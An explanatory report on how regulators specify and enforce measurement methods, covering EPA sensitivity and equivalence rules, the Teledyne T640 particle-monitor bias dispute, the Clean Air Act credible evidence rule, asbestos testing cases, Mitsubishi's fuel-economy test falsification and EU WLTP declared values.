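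Hanlon illustrated the second route with a criterion of 2.0 parts per trillion and a method that quantifies from 5.0. If the method finds 6 parts per trillion, the permit writer knows that the discharge exceeds the criterion. If it finds nothing, the true value could still be 4, and the method does not qualify. The 2007 memo had allowed this route for routine monitoring under a permit as well, but the 2014 rule allows it only in applications. (A counterpart in AI testing would be a minimum standard of elicitation, the effort made to bring out what a model can do.)

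Requiring the most sensitive approved method can still leave a large gap between the regulatory limit and what laboratories can measure. For the pesticide chlordane, Maurer reported a Great Lakes criterion of 0.25 nanograms per litre in 2008, when laboratories could measure only down to 14. A discharge at 40 times the criterion could go undetected even with the most sensitive approved method.

### Objections to the sensitivity rule

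EPA received 25 comment letters on its proposal, mostly from public sewage works and industry groups. Several commenters objected that accuracy, precision and selectivity mattered as well as sensitivity. EPA replied that it had already considered those qualities when it approved each method. The reply is reasonable if approval is rigorous, but approval does not guarantee that two methods give the same result.

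Commenters gave an example of how the qualities can conflict. Gas chromatography alone can sometimes detect lower concentrations of an organic pollutant than gas chromatography combined with mass spectrometry, but the combination is better at confirming which substance is present. A plant could therefore have to use gas chromatography alone and report a harmless compound as a regulated one. EPA answered that the combined method qualifies whenever it can measure at the permit limit. If it cannot, the plant must first try to remove the interfering compounds from its samples, and the permit authority can approve the combined method if documented attempts fail.

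At such low levels of mercury, dust or a dirty sampling tube can contaminate a sample, and industry argued that clean sampling was impossible at many sites. EPA said that sewage plants had eliminated measured violations by adopting clean sampling. This supports both sides, because the precautions were feasible but careless sampling could make a plant appear to break the law. A plant that can document that clean sampling is impossible may use the next most sensitive suitable method. The Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *Low-Level Mercury Method* requires plants to support a claim of contamination with a blank, a sample of clean water handled in the same way. Plants may not subtract the mercury in a field blank from their reported result.

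Other commenters feared that the rule would force everyone to use the most sensitive method, even in remote places far from a qualified laboratory. EPA replied that any approved method that can measure at the level of the criterion is acceptable. In practice, there may be few methods to choose from. For mercury at the Great Lakes wildlife criterion, only Method 1631E in the table qualifies. Florida requires that method by name for standards below 200 parts per trillion.

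EPA conceded that a more sensitive method might reveal a previously undetected pollutant and force a plant to install new treatment, even though its permit limit had not changed. EPA did not estimate the cost, because it assumes in its analyses that plants already comply with existing limits. It did make an exception for some "no detect" limits. If the treatment technology used to set such a limit may not reduce the pollutant to the level a newer method can measure, the permit authority can keep using the method on which the limit was based. By making this exception, EPA accepted the argument that changing a method can change how strict a limit is.

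### Proving that two methods agree

Agreement with a reference method is harder to specify than sensitivity, which can be stated as a single number, and rules differ on who has to prove it. EU rules on spirits let a laboratory use an alternative to the official method, on its director's responsibility, if the alternative is at least as accurate and precise. In EU food microbiology, Commission Regulation (EC) No 2073/2005 has set conditions for using alternative methods since 2006. Many microbiological tests report only whether a bacterium is present, so the comparison is between positive and negative results. If the reference method finds *Salmonella* in 50 samples and a faster test finds it in 47 of them, the faster test has missed three contaminated samples, even if its results are consistent.

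The US rules on PM2.5, airborne particles up to about 2.5 micrometres across, are more elaborate. Under the reference method, technicians weigh a filter, draw air through it for 24 hours and weigh it again. A manufacturer that wants EPA to designate another instrument as an equivalent method must run it beside reference samplers and show that the results agree within set tolerances.

For continuous monitors, the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) requires five test campaigns. Two are in the Los Angeles basin or California's Central Valley, one in winter and one in summer. The others are in a western city in winter, a Midwestern city in winter, and a northeastern or mid-Atlantic city in summer. Each campaign needs at least 23 valid sets of simultaneous measurements, normally from three monitors of each kind. This variety matters because an instrument may work well in dry cold and badly in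 humid heat.

The manufacturer then plots the new monitor's results against those of the reference method and fits a straight line:

new reading = slope × reference reading + intercept

With perfect agreement, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. The rule allows a slope from 0.90 to 1.10 and an intercept from −2 to 2 micrograms per cubic metre, with tighter intercept limits for some slopes. The correlation, which measures how closely the points follow the line, must be at least 0.93 to 0.95, depending on how much pollution levels varied during the test. Correlation alone would not be enough, since a monitor that always reads exactly 20% high has a correlation of 1.

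FindLaw (2025) gives the same tolerances in a version current to January 2025. EPA built the intercept bounds in 2007 around a reading of about 15 micrograms per cubic metre, which was then the annual standard. It lowered the standard to 9.0 in 2024. The table shows the lowest and highest readings that the slope and intercept rules allow at each level.

| Reference reading | Lowest permitted reading | Highest permitted reading | Largest permitted errors |
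|---|---|---|---|
| 15.0 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 15% low, 14% high |
| 9.0 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 24% low, 21% high |

A fixed allowance of 2 micrograms matters more at a lower concentration. Where the concentration is exactly at the new standard, two monitors that both satisfy the rule could differ by 4 micrograms, with one reading well below the standard and the other well above it.

### The T640 dispute

EPA designated the Teledyne T640 and its variant, the T640X, as equivalent methods in 2016. The monitors estimate particle mass from the light the particles scatter. EPA (2024) reports that users liked their precise, frequent data and low maintenance, and that the number in use rose from about 30 in 2017 to about 400 in 2023. State agencies soon noticed that the monitors read about 20% higher than reference samplers beside them, and even higher in smoke. An error of that size at 9 micrograms would fit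 within the tolerances above, so the designation did not rule it out.

In April 2023, EPA approved a correction developed by Teledyne, and in 2024 it applied the correction to data going back to 2017. According to the state environmental agency Georgia EPD (2026), the software multiplies low readings by about 0.81. For higher readings, it instead subtracts 1.861 micrograms if the reading exceeds 10 and the air is at 20°C or below, or 0.925 micrograms if the reading exceeds 5 and the air is warmer.

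Subtracting a fixed amount cannot remove a percentage error at every concentration. For a hypothetical monitor that always reads 20% high, the next table compares Teledyne's correction with Georgia's proposal to multiply every reading by the same factor.

| Reference reading | Uncorrected reading | Teledyne correction, cold air | Teledyne correction, warm air | Georgia's single factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
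| 10 | 12 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| 25 | 30 | 28.1 | 29.1 | 24.4 |

The error varies in real monitors, but Georgia found the same pattern when it compared about 68,000 pairs of daily measurements from 217 sites nationwide. According to the NR3 Coalition's *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026), corrected readings were still 6.4% too high on average, and 31% of the sites had a bias above 10%. At the average bias, an area with reference sampler readings between about 8.5 and 9.0 micrograms would appear to break the standard. The coalition also cites state analyses that found remaining biases of 10 to 22% at three sites in Oklahoma and 8 to 37% at six in Texas.

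EPA has defended the correction as an improvement. In its response to comments, EPA (2024) rejected the charge that the 20°C threshold was arbitrary, saying that national data showed the bias shifting at that temperature. It also reported that significantly more sites had better data with the correction than without it. This is compatible with Georgia's finding, because a correction can help most sites and still leave many with a large error. In answers for monitoring agencies, EPA's Tim Hanley (2023) had warned that sites with heavy woodsmoke might keep an unacceptably high bias.

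The NR3 Coalition represents manufacturers and other industries that would face costly controls if more areas exceeded the standard. In January 2026 it asked EPA to stop using T640 data in decisions that impose costs. The coalition has an interest in lower readings, but the bias is real, and state agencies make the same complaint. AAPCA's *RFC 26002* (2026), a letter from an association of state and local air agencies, says that agencies are invalidating T640 measurements and switching to other instruments. Georgia now uses reference samplers as the primary monitors at almost all its T640 sites.

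The agencies adopted the T640 because it was convenient and EPA had designated it as equivalent. They were not seeking favourable results, since the T640 made their air look dirtier. Their return to the reference method may be fully justified, but it also lowers the pollution they report. An agency whose monitors read too low would have less reason to replace them.

The dispute also shows why accuracy and agreement with reference samplers are different goals. EPA's own audit samplers showed a smaller T640 bias than the states' reference samplers did, which suggests that the states' samplers may read somewhat low. Georgia EPD argues that equivalent monitors should match the states' samplers anyway, because most of the health studies behind the standard used such measurements. If those measurements were 10% too low, the standard would also be 10% too low, and a perfectly accurate monitor would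 make it stricter than intended.

### The choice that remains

Methods that all meet a performance requirement can still differ enough to change a compliance result. A 2024 study by NCASI, the research body of the US forest products industry, compared equivalent monitors with reference samplers before the T640 correction. According to the summary in NCASI's *Journal Articles*, light-scattering monitors read 28% high on average, while beta attenuation monitors, which measure how much radiation the collected particles absorb, read 12% high. If the reference reading were 8.0 micrograms, a light-scattering monitor with the average error would read 10.2 and a beta attenuation monitor just under 9.0. An agency could therefore get a fail or a pass by choosing between two EPA-approved instruments.

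An instrument's settings can matter as much. The T640 heats incoming air to control its humidity, because water makes particles swell and scatter more light. Its manual requires a setting of 35% relative humidity. From January to July 2025, Georgia EPD ran one monitor at that setting and another at 5% at a site in Macon. The first read 14.6% high and the second 15.0% low. If the reference reading were 9.0, the two monitors would show 10.3 and 7.7. A performance requirement that left the setting open would let the operator choose almost any result in between, so EPA has to prescribe how the instrument is operated as well as test its performance.

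Recovery criteria leave similar room for methods to give different results. A rule that accepts any method recovering between 80 and 110% of a pollutant would allow the method from the earlier example, which loses a fifth of it. That method turns a true value of 12 into an average of 9.6, just inside the limit of 10, while a method at the top of the range would give 13.2. Requiring laboratories to correct their results for recovery would remove much of the difference, if somebody checks the recovery figure on samples like the firm's.

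Regulators can reduce the remaining choice in other ways. They can make a firm commit to a method before it sees any results, keep a referee method for disputes, or require continuing comparison with the reference method after approval. EPA moved toward the last of these in March 2024, when it finalised a provision for calibrating equivalent particle monitors against the reference samplers that agencies routinely operate. Its science advisers had also suggested revising the tolerances. Tighter tolerances would leave firms less room to choose a method for its favourable results, but they would also exclude more instruments, including some whose hourly readings are useful to the public. If only one method can meet the requirement, as with mercury at the Great Lakes wildlife criterion, a performance rule has the same effect as naming that method until a laboratory develops another.

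## The case for letting other evidence override the official test

A named method or a set of performance criteria controls how a laboratory measures, but not how often. A limit on chimney smoke applies all year, while the official test may take place on a single day that the plant's owner chose. Supporters of allowing other evidence argue that a regulator with good proof of a violation on another day should be able to use it, even though nobody ran the official test. American regulators and industry have disputed this since the 1980s under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

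### Kaiser Steel and the 1990 amendments

Opacity is the share of light that a plume of smoke blocks. In Method 9, EPA's reference test for opacity, a trained observer watches the plume with the sun at a set angle. EPA lacked Method 9 observations for some of the violations it alleged against Kaiser Steel, so it offered expert testimony about the smoke instead. In 1984, a federal district court in California rejected the testimony. The judge read EPA's own regulations as making Method 9 the only acceptable proof, so EPA could establish violations only on days when someone had performed the test. *The Clean Air Act's Credible Evidence Rule* (1999), a note in the Vermont Law Review, adds that the ruling tied EPA to tests that might be outdated or cost more than comparable ones.

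Congress responded in 1990, but its wording was open to dispute. The Act already let EPA bring a case "on the basis of any information available" to it. Congress kept that provision and amended the section on penalties, so that a court setting a fine must now consider how long the violation lasted, "as established by any credible evidence". According to a Senate committee report, the amendment overruled Kaiser Steel.

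Industry read the amendment more narrowly, arguing that a reference test must still prove the first violation and that other evidence can then show only how long it continued (Van Cleve and Holman, *Promise and Reality in the Enforcement of the Amended Clean Air Act*, 1997). Senator Chafee had described the provision in much the same way when he introduced his views on the bill in 1989. EPA gave more weight to the committee report and adopted the broader reading.

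### EPA's rule and its reasons

EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) changed five sections of the agency's regulations so that they do not rule out "any credible evidence" of whether a plant would have passed the official test. Such evidence can be enough by itself. The agency's press announcement, *Clean Air Act Credible Evidence Rule Finalized* (1997), gives continuous monitoring data, engineering analyses and witness testimony as examples. Indirect measurements can also count. A device that burns off solvent vapours has to be hot enough to work, so its temperature log can show when it was failing. Plants can use the same kinds of evidence to defend themselves.

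EPA's main argument was that compliance was rarely checked. Citing a 1990 report by Congress's auditors, EPA estimated that on-site inspections happened about once a year and reference tests about once every five years. A reference test could cost up to $100,000 and take a week or more. Pennsylvania officials had estimated that an inspection might be 50 times less likely than continuous monitoring to detect a violation.

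Plants also typically scheduled and ran the tests themselves, so an operator could "fine tune" the process and the pollution controls beforehand. The result could be accurate for the day of the test but unrepresentative of the rest of the year. A better reference method would not solve this problem, but a continuous record might, because it would cover ordinary operation, as a car's onboard fuel meter covers ordinary driving.

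In a lawsuit over the Hayden power plant in Colorado, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, used data from the plant's own monitors to allege more than 19,000 violations of a 20% opacity limit over five years. The owners replied that only Method 9 could prove a violation. But Van Cleve and Holman point out that the owners had argued in an earlier proceeding that the monitors were so superior to Method 9 that the monitors' data should be conclusive. In 1995, the court accepted the monitoring data. It noted that a citizens' group would probably need access to the site to use Method 9, and that asking for access would warn the company.

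### Why frequent measurement can make a limit stricter

Industry mainly objected that a limit based on occasional tests becomes stricter when regulators enforce it with continuous data. Emissions vary from hour to hour even at a well-run plant, and some companies argued that EPA had allowed for this by testing so rarely. They said certain standards were based on plants complying only 95% of the time, so a plant tested once a year would fail about once in twenty years. If the same plant ran all year and a monitor checked it every hour, it would exceed the same limit in about 438 hours a year.

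To avoid those violations, the plant would have to pollute less. Suppose the limit is 10 and the plant's hourly emissions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If they average 8.36, the plant exceeds the limit in 5% of hours. To exceed it in only one hour a year, the plant would have to average about 6.3, roughly a quarter less, which might require new equipment.

Industry also had a precedent. In the 1973 Portland Cement case, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) warned EPA that using one technique to set a standard and a significantly different one to enforce it raised serious questions about whether the standard was valid.

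EPA compared continuous monitoring to police radar, which catches more speeding drivers without changing the speed limit. Industry preferred a comparison with fuel economy. A car might average 30 miles per gallon over a full tank but do much worse while climbing a hill, so measuring it moment by moment would give very different results. Van Cleve and Holman found this analogy flawed because the momentary readings, properly averaged over the whole tank, give the same 30 miles per gallon.

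So the objection depends heavily on the averaging period, the time over which emissions are averaged before they are compared with the limit. EPA said that existing averaging periods would still apply. The table shows how much the averaging period matters for the plant that averages 8.36.

| Averaging period | Share of periods above the limit | Expected exceedances in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 438 |
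| 3 hours | 0.2% | 6 |
| 24 hours | Almost none | Almost none |

These figures assume that each hour varies independently. Real faults can last for many hours, so averaging would help less than the table suggests. Even so, a well-run plant faces little risk from continuous data under a daily-average standard, and much more under an hourly one.

EPA also denied ever agreeing to tolerate violations between tests. The Act defines an emission standard as a limit that applies "on a continuous basis". EPA's regulations excuse specific periods, such as startup and malfunction, which would make little sense if plants only had to comply on test days. If infrequent testing were part of the standard, EPA could not fairly order an extra test at a plant it suspected of violations.

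Van Cleve and Holman found little or no support in EPA's records for the claim that the agency had expected some non-compliance. Industry's witnesses relied on their memories of informal conversations. The two lawyers thought that even if such an understanding had existed, it could not limit enforcement, because the public had been excluded from it.

The evidence on whether plants could comply continuously was mixed. In a 1993 study of one EPA region, 95% of plants with sulphur dioxide monitors met their limits at least about 97% of the time. EPA took this as evidence that the standards were achievable, especially since the remaining 3% included periods that the rules excuse. But 3% of a year is about 260 hours, and unless the rules excused nearly all of those hours, some plants would have violated their limits every year, and a test every five years would usually have missed the violations.

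EPA had also asked industry several times to identify standards that a well-run plant could not meet. It received a statistical reanalysis of its own data and a one-page graph for an unnamed boiler. Both are weak support for industry's claim, but companies had a reason not to volunteer evidence that they were breaking the law.

### Fair notice

Firms also complained that they could not know what evidence the government might use against them. Managers must certify each year that their plant complies with its permit, and some feared that they would have to "go through every file drawer" before signing. EPA's 1993 proposal had listed kinds of evidence it would presume credible, but the final rule dropped the lists as confusing and unnecessary, which left firms with less guidance.

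EPA replied that fair notice concerns what a firm must do, not how the government may prove a violation. Courts hear all kinds of evidence in other cases without a list published beforehand. EPA expected most of the evidence against larger plants to come from monitoring that their permits already required. Managers did not have to search every document, but they could not ignore obvious signs of a violation.

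Industry had a better argument based on EPA's past statements. In 1973, EPA had said that it would not generally use data from continuous monitors to determine compliance. The monitors were there to check that plants maintained their equipment. If a company had installed one on that understanding, EPA could now use its readings to prove a violation. EPA answered that monitors had become cheaper and more accurate, and that its earlier policy had allowed for a later rule. This answer is reasonable for violations after 1997, but it does not justify using the new rule to punish earlier ones.

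A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in 2005 in a case against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Method 9 tests had covered at most 0.5% of its Alabama plant's operating time. The court accepted EPA's comparison with police radar, but it refused to consider monitoring data from before May 1999, when Alabama adopted its own credible evidence rule. The judges reasoned that if the rule had changed nothing, EPA would not have needed to insist that every state adopt it.

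EPA also said that it would concentrate on serious violations. This reassures firms only partly, since private citizens can also sue under the Act and need not follow EPA's priorities. However, EPA had reviewed citizens' lawsuits under the Clean Water Act and found that citizens generally did not sue over minor or sporadic violations.

### The reference test as the benchmark

EPA's main safeguard is that other evidence must bear on what the reference test would have shown. EPA likened its reference methods to the national standards that laboratories use to calibrate instruments. A monitor reading above the limit is therefore evidence of a violation but does not prove one. Suppose the limit is 10 and a plant's monitor reads 10% higher than the reference method. A reading of 10.5 implies a reference result of about 9.5, which complies, while a reading of 11.5 implies about 10.5, which exceeds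 the limit.

Other evidence does not have to reproduce every condition of the official test. An opacity monitor has its own light source, so EPA saw no need to prove that the sun was shining during a reading. EPA already used these monitors to certify Method 9 observers.

Plant operating conditions are more contentious. Some test procedures require the plant to run at a stated percentage of its capacity. EPA maintained that the limit still applies at other loads and that evidence collected at those loads can prove a violation. Van Cleve and Holman had argued before the final rule that such data would not be comparable. If a furnace pollutes more at half load than at full load, evidence from half load could reveal a violation that a correctly performed official test at full load would miss.

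The benchmark largely resolves the objection about changing methods if someone has compared the two methods at the plant or at one like it. Without that comparison, a court has to rely on expert opinion about a test that nobody performed. The objection about frequency remains, because being able to pass the test in every hour of the year is harder than passing it once every five years.

On frequency, EPA has to rely on its argument that the law always required continuous compliance. The wording of the Act supports this, so the rule probably did not change what most standards legally required, though it did make some of them more demanding in practice. If a well-run plant cannot meet an old limit hour by hour, the better remedy is to revise the limit or its averaging period, because leaving the limit in place and promising not to enforce it strictly would give firms much less certainty. EPA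 invited companies to petition for such revisions.

### What the courts have decided

Trade associations for carmakers, steel producers, oil companies and other industries challenged the rule. In *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case as not ripe, meaning it was too early to decide. The court saw "too many imponderables" because there were about 130 reference tests and nobody could list in advance everything that might count as credible evidence. It also found EPA's requirement that evidence be "related" to a reference test "highly abstruse". A company later sued by EPA or a citizens' group could argue in its defence that the rule had made its standard stricter. The court dismissed a similar challenge in 1999.

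*Test Methods Matter* (Howard, Guerrero and Ohta, 2010) describes later rulings, in which courts mostly accepted continuous monitoring data but did not treat them as superior to the reference test. In 2003, an environmental group asked a court in New Mexico to exclude a power company's Method 9 results, arguing that the company's monitoring data were irrefutable. The court refused and let the company use Method 9 to contest the data. In another case, Georgia Power had no Method 9 results and instead attacked the reliability of its own monitors, but it did not persuade the court.

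The rule also has limits outside enforcement. In 2009, the buyer of a chemical plant tried to use other evidence to show that the seller had breached their contract by violating the plant's permit. The court accepted only the test methods named in the permit.

Neither an amendment to the credible evidence rule nor a new court challenge to it appears to have been reported in 2025 or 2026. EPA has been reconsidering many other air rules since it announced 31 deregulatory actions in March 2025.

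### When the regulator chooses the method

A regulator that can use any credible evidence can also choose the evidence that favours its case. An inspector who runs ten tests on a compliant plant and relies on the highest result gains the same advantage as a violator that reports only its lowest.

EPA had tried to change a test in its own favour as early as the 1970s, at the Donner Hanna coke plant in New York. The official method averaged 24 observations of the smoke, but EPA wanted to use a stopwatch technique that did not average. If four of the observations showed 60% opacity and the other twenty showed 5%, the average would be about 14%, which meets a 20% limit, but a method without averaging would pick up the four dense puffs. In 1979, a court ruled that EPA could not enforce the new technique without first adopting it through public rulemaking.

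The same problem arose in a criminal case against San Diego Gas & Electric, which removed more than nine miles of underground gas pipe in 2000 and 2001. The pipe's coating was an inch or more thick and had several layers, one of which contained asbestos and was less than half a millimetre thick. Federal rules on asbestos removal applied only if the coating contained more than 1% asbestos. The official method, adopted in 1990, required laboratories to analyse each layer and then average the results across the whole coating. Under a method that EPA published in 1993, laboratories reported each layer separately.

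The choice of method could decide whether the rules applied. If the only asbestos in a 25-millimetre coating is in a half-millimetre layer that is 50% asbestos, the coating averages 1%, but the 1993 method would give 50% for that layer. Prosecutors argued that the whole coating was subject to the rules if any layer exceeded 1%.

EPA had a plausible safety reason for preferring the newer method, since averaging can make a material with one asbestos-rich layer appear asbestos-free. But it had never put the method through rulemaking, so the trial court dismissed the asbestos charges in 2006. The government obtained a new indictment and retested a few grams of surviving debris with averaging. According to Howard and colleagues, who represented the company, results that had been 37 to 42% fell to between 1.55 and 3.66%. The company's own tests gave 0.7 to 1%.

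Even the official method therefore left room for disagreement. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Changing the Rules During Closing Arguments*, a summary of its brief for the defence, argues that errors in measuring the thin asbestos layer could have doubled the result. The choice of sample also mattered, because a fragment of the 25-millimetre coating that had lost half its asbestos-free material would average nearly 2% asbestos instead of 1%.

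A jury convicted the company, an employee and a contractor in 2007, but the judge ordered a new trial because of doubts about the government's tests. Prosecutors argued that the credible evidence rule made all their results admissible. An appeals court upheld the order in March 2009, as reported in WLF's *United States v. San Diego Gas & Electric Co*, an account by another group that supported the defence. The court ruled that a trial judge could exclude misleading evidence even if the credible evidence rule applied. The trial judge then barred all 27 samples the government wanted to use, as Law360's *US' Asbestos Evidence Barred In San Diego Gas Case* also reported. Prosecutors dropped the case in October 2009.

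Howard and colleagues were defending their own client's position, but the rulings support their central point that EPA could not replace the legal definition of regulated material with a test it preferred. A result can still have value, however, when the test departs from an official procedure. Later in 2009, a court in Michigan admitted asbestos tests that had not strictly followed the 1990 method. The material was a uniform, single-layer roof panel, so averaging made no difference, and there was no sign that the debris differed from the rest of the panel.

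At least ten states have written the 1993 method into their own asbestos rules, which gives companies the notice that EPA failed to provide. But some of these states accept either method, so a company and an inspector there could test the same pipe coating by different approved methods and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies to it.

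## Do firms pick the favourable method when they are free to?

Firms often know which of two lawful methods will favour them. It is harder to establish whether they act on that knowledge, because a firm could get the same favourable figure by picking the best results from a single method or by making results up.

An ideal study would let half of a group of similar firms choose their method, assign a method to the rest, and compare all the results with the true values. The available evidence is less direct. It includes a carmaker that ignored the legal test for 25 years, cannabis labels that fail retests, banks that estimate their own risks, and a randomised trial of who pays the auditor.

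### Mitsubishi's own coasting test

Mitsubishi Motors used its own test method even though Japanese law did not let it choose freely. The regulator adopted a coastdown test for diesel cars in 1985 and for petrol cars in 1990, alongside one or two other approved procedures. By December 1991, Mitsubishi was instead submitting data from an in-house "high-speed coasting test", and it did so for almost every model over about 25 years.

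Mitsubishi admitted this in April 2016, after Nissan found discrepancies in minicars that Mitsubishi built for it. According to Autoblog (2016), the problem affected about 625,000 vehicles. Mitsubishi then appointed an outside committee of three former prosecutors and a former Toyota executive, chaired by Keiichi Watanabe (渡辺). The committee interviewed 154 people. Most of what follows comes from its report, 渡辺, 八重樫 and colleagues' *燃費不正問題に関する調査報告書* (2016).

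Both tests are coastdowns. In the current legal test, engineers time the car as it slows by 10 km/h around each of eight set speeds, from 20 to 90 km/h. They do this at least three times in each direction, and the longest time must be no more than 1.1 times the shortest. In Mitsubishi's in-house test, the driver accelerated to 150 km/h, or 90% of the car's top speed, and let the car roll down to 10 km/h. This test also required at least three runs each way, but the company's instructions did not clearly limit which data the engineers could use.

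Engineers seem to have first switched methods for convenience. They found the legally required test laborious because they had to record the weather and repeat runs until the wind and the spread of times were acceptable, and they already had high-speed data from developing the car. The committee found no evidence that managers ordered the switch or that they told staff to follow the law.

The official form required coasting times, which the in-house test did not produce. In late 1991, one engineer was also short of time because the 1992 Galant was due for approval that December, but the test car would not be ready until the end of the month. He asked a colleague for a program that worked backwards from a resistance figure to a plausible set of times, with three runs in each direction, all within the permitted spread. Staff then picked a day with suitable weather and entered its date and conditions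 on the form.

Mitsubishi had several opportunities to stop. In 2005, at a presentation for recruits, a new employee recommended following the legal method. In 2007, the company changed its manual to require the legal method, but engineers carried on as before. In 2011, employees reported falsified test records in a staff survey. The head of the testing department questioned his own managers and reported no problem.

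Developers of four models did use the legal test, apparently because they had little experience of the Japanese market and did not know the usual practice. The certification staff replaced or adjusted their figures anyway.

### From selected readings to invented ones

The committee found that by December 2005 at the latest, staff were also lowering resistance figures to meet fuel-economy targets. The clearest example is the eK Wagon, a minicar that Mitsubishi developed with Nissan. Managers raised its target five times, from 26.4 to 29.2 kilometres per litre, according to Mitsubishi Motors' *Regarding the Report to MLIT Concerning Improper Conduct in Fuel Consumption Testing*.

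Engineers tested the car in Thailand because the heat there could produce lower resistance than in Japan. The readings varied widely, and the engineers fitted their curve to the lowest ones. For later models, they stopped testing and adjusted the earlier figure. The table tracks the rolling-resistance coefficient (tyre drag as a share of the car's weight) of the two-wheel-drive, high-economy version. The values come from the committee's summary, 渡辺, 八重樫 and colleagues' *燃費不正問題に関する調査報告書の概要* (2016).

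| Model year | Coefficient submitted | Where it came from | Claimed economy (km/L) | Economy on retest (km/L) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.0055 | Lowest readings from Thailand | 29.2 | 27.1 | 7% |
| 2015 | 0.0049 | Curve redrawn lower, with no new test | 30.0 | 26.5 | 12% |
| 2016 | 0.0042 | Copied from another model's invented figure | 30.4 | 26.1 | 14% |

The car's reported figures improved every year, but in the retests it got slightly worse. The committee accepted that the 2014 figure had some theoretical basis, because it at least came from real readings, but found none for the later ones. One engineer defended a further 10% cut by saying that some data points lay below the existing curve, but those points existed only at low speeds. A colleague responsible for checking the 2015 figures first advised him against lowering the curve, but gave in when he said the car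 would otherwise miss its target.

Mitsubishi had strong incentives to report good fuel economy and faced weak penalties for falsifying it. Good fuel economy helped sell the car and could qualify buyers for tax reductions. Fuel economy was not part of the safety and emissions standards that a model had to meet, so the committee thought a car would not lose its approval over false data.

### Separating the method from the selection

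The in-house test itself may have had little effect. In January 2001, Mitsubishi compared it with the legal test and found that the results differed by at most 2.3%. In its statement, which Autoblog reprinted, the company did not say which test gave the more favourable results.

Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, later had the cars retested by the legal method. The four minicar models fell short of their declared fuel economy by about 5 to 16%, with an average of 11% (MLIT's *三菱自動車工業製軽自動車４車種の確認試験結果について* (2016)). In August 2016, the ministry reported that eight of nine other models also fell short. The average shortfall was 4.2% and the largest was 8.8% (MLIT's *三菱自動車工業製自動車及びスズキ製自動車の確認試験結果について* (2016)).

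If the in-house test always favoured Mitsubishi by the full 2.3%, and this carried over entirely to fuel economy, the method would explain about a fifth of the average shortfall for the minicars and just over half of it for the other models. The real share is probably smaller, since 2.3% was the largest difference in the comparison and tyre and air resistance account for only part of a car's fuel use. But these rough estimates rely on Mitsubishi's own comparison, which was 15 years old by the time of the scandal.

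Suzuki's case also suggests that an unapproved method does not by itself inflate results. Suzuki measured the resistance of tyres, brakes, transmission and bodywork separately and added the results. Its *Report to MLIT on Investigation* attributes this choice to the wind at its test track, which stands on a hill near the sea. When the ministry retested 26 Suzuki models by the legal method, all of them had better fuel economy than Suzuki had declared. MLIT's *燃費不正問題の概要と国土交通省の対応* attributes Suzuki's conduct to a wish to save work and Mitsubishi's to a wish for better figures. Both companies departed from the legal method and only Mitsubishi's figures were inflated, though two cases are weak evidence.

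Mitsubishi also got favourable results from the legal test. Its software for that test originally allowed no more than 10 runs. In June 2012, the testing department removed the limit and made the software automatically select the three runs with the lowest resistance. MLIT's *燃費・排出ガス試験に係る不正行為への対応について（追加指示）* (2016) found that the company was still using this version to remeasure its cars after the scandal broke, and did up to 33 runs for its RVR model.

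On 28 April 2016, government testers told the department that they make about five runs and use the three around the median. But in May, Mitsubishi's staff again selected the lowest runs for two models. The company then ran several fuel tests on rollers and published the best result.

The next table shows how large an effect this kind of selection can have. It assumes that the test is unbiased and that single runs have a standard deviation of 3%, an illustrative figure and not Mitsubishi's.

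| Runs used | Average distance below the true resistance, in standard deviations | Understatement of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 3 of 5 | 0 | None |
| Lowest 3 of 10 | 1.07 | About 3% |
| Lowest 3 of 33 | 1.72 | About 5% |
| Lowest 3 of 70 | 2.05 | About 6% |

The rule that coasting times must agree within a factor of 1.1 gives little protection, because the three shortest times from many runs are usually close together.

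The Mirage shows that using the legal method did not guarantee an accurate figure. Mitsubishi had measured it by the legal coastdown in March 2012, with 70 runs, but the car achieved only 24.0 kilometres per litre in the ministry's test, 5.5% below the declared 25.4. Selection among those runs is a plausible explanation, but so is alteration, because the Mirage was among the four models whose figures the certification staff had altered.

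So the Mitsubishi case is weak evidence that firms choose methods for their bias, but much stronger evidence that a firm under pressure will exploit any gap in the procedure. The engineers adopted their own test to save work, and nobody outside the company checked the data it produced. When the targets became too hard to meet, they began to select from those data and eventually to invent them.

### When a high reading is worth more

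European carmakers faced an unusual incentive when the EU replaced its old vehicle test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), with the WLTP. Normally a carmaker wants a low figure for carbon dioxide. But the EU planned to calculate new targets from how the same cars performed in both tests in 2020:

2021 target = 2020 WLTP average × (2020 NEDC target ÷ 2020 NEDC average)

A carmaker therefore gained from a low NEDC figure and a high WLTP figure. Suppose its cars average 95 grams per kilometre under NEDC, exactly its target, and 115 under WLTP. Its 2021 target is then 115. If it declares WLTP values 4.5% too high, both its average and its 2021 target rise to about 120. In 2021, it can declare the true 115 and beat the target by about 4% without improving its cars.

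The gain would have lasted for years, because the EU also based later targets on the 2021 level. A 15% cut from 115 grams gives a 2025 target of about 98, while the same cut from 120 gives 102. Since the later baseline was an average across the industry, carmakers that declared honest values would have benefited when others inflated theirs.

In July 2018, European Commission staff reported signs that this was happening. In the test data they examined, declared WLTP values averaged about 4.5% higher than the values measured in the same tests, and some were about 13% higher. They also found tests run with the stop-start system switched off or begun with a depleted battery, both of which raise fuel consumption.

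A declared value above the measured one can have an innocent explanation, because production cars vary and a carmaker may want a margin in case an inspector tests a slightly worse one. The size of some gaps and the choice of test settings make this less convincing as a full explanation, but the figures don't establish motive. The EU removed most of the incentive before 2020 by basing the new targets on measured values instead of declared ones and by requiring consistent settings in the two tests.

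The law prescribed both tests, so the carmakers were not choosing between methods. They could choose the settings and the number they declared, and they appear to have used this freedom to raise emissions figures once high figures became valuable.

### Cannabis growers and their laboratories

In US states where cannabis is legal, growers usually have to send samples to a licensed private laboratory, which they choose and pay. The laboratory measures THC, the main intoxicating compound. Many buyers treat the THC percentage as a sign of quality, so growers can charge more when it is high and have a reason to switch laboratories when their results are low.

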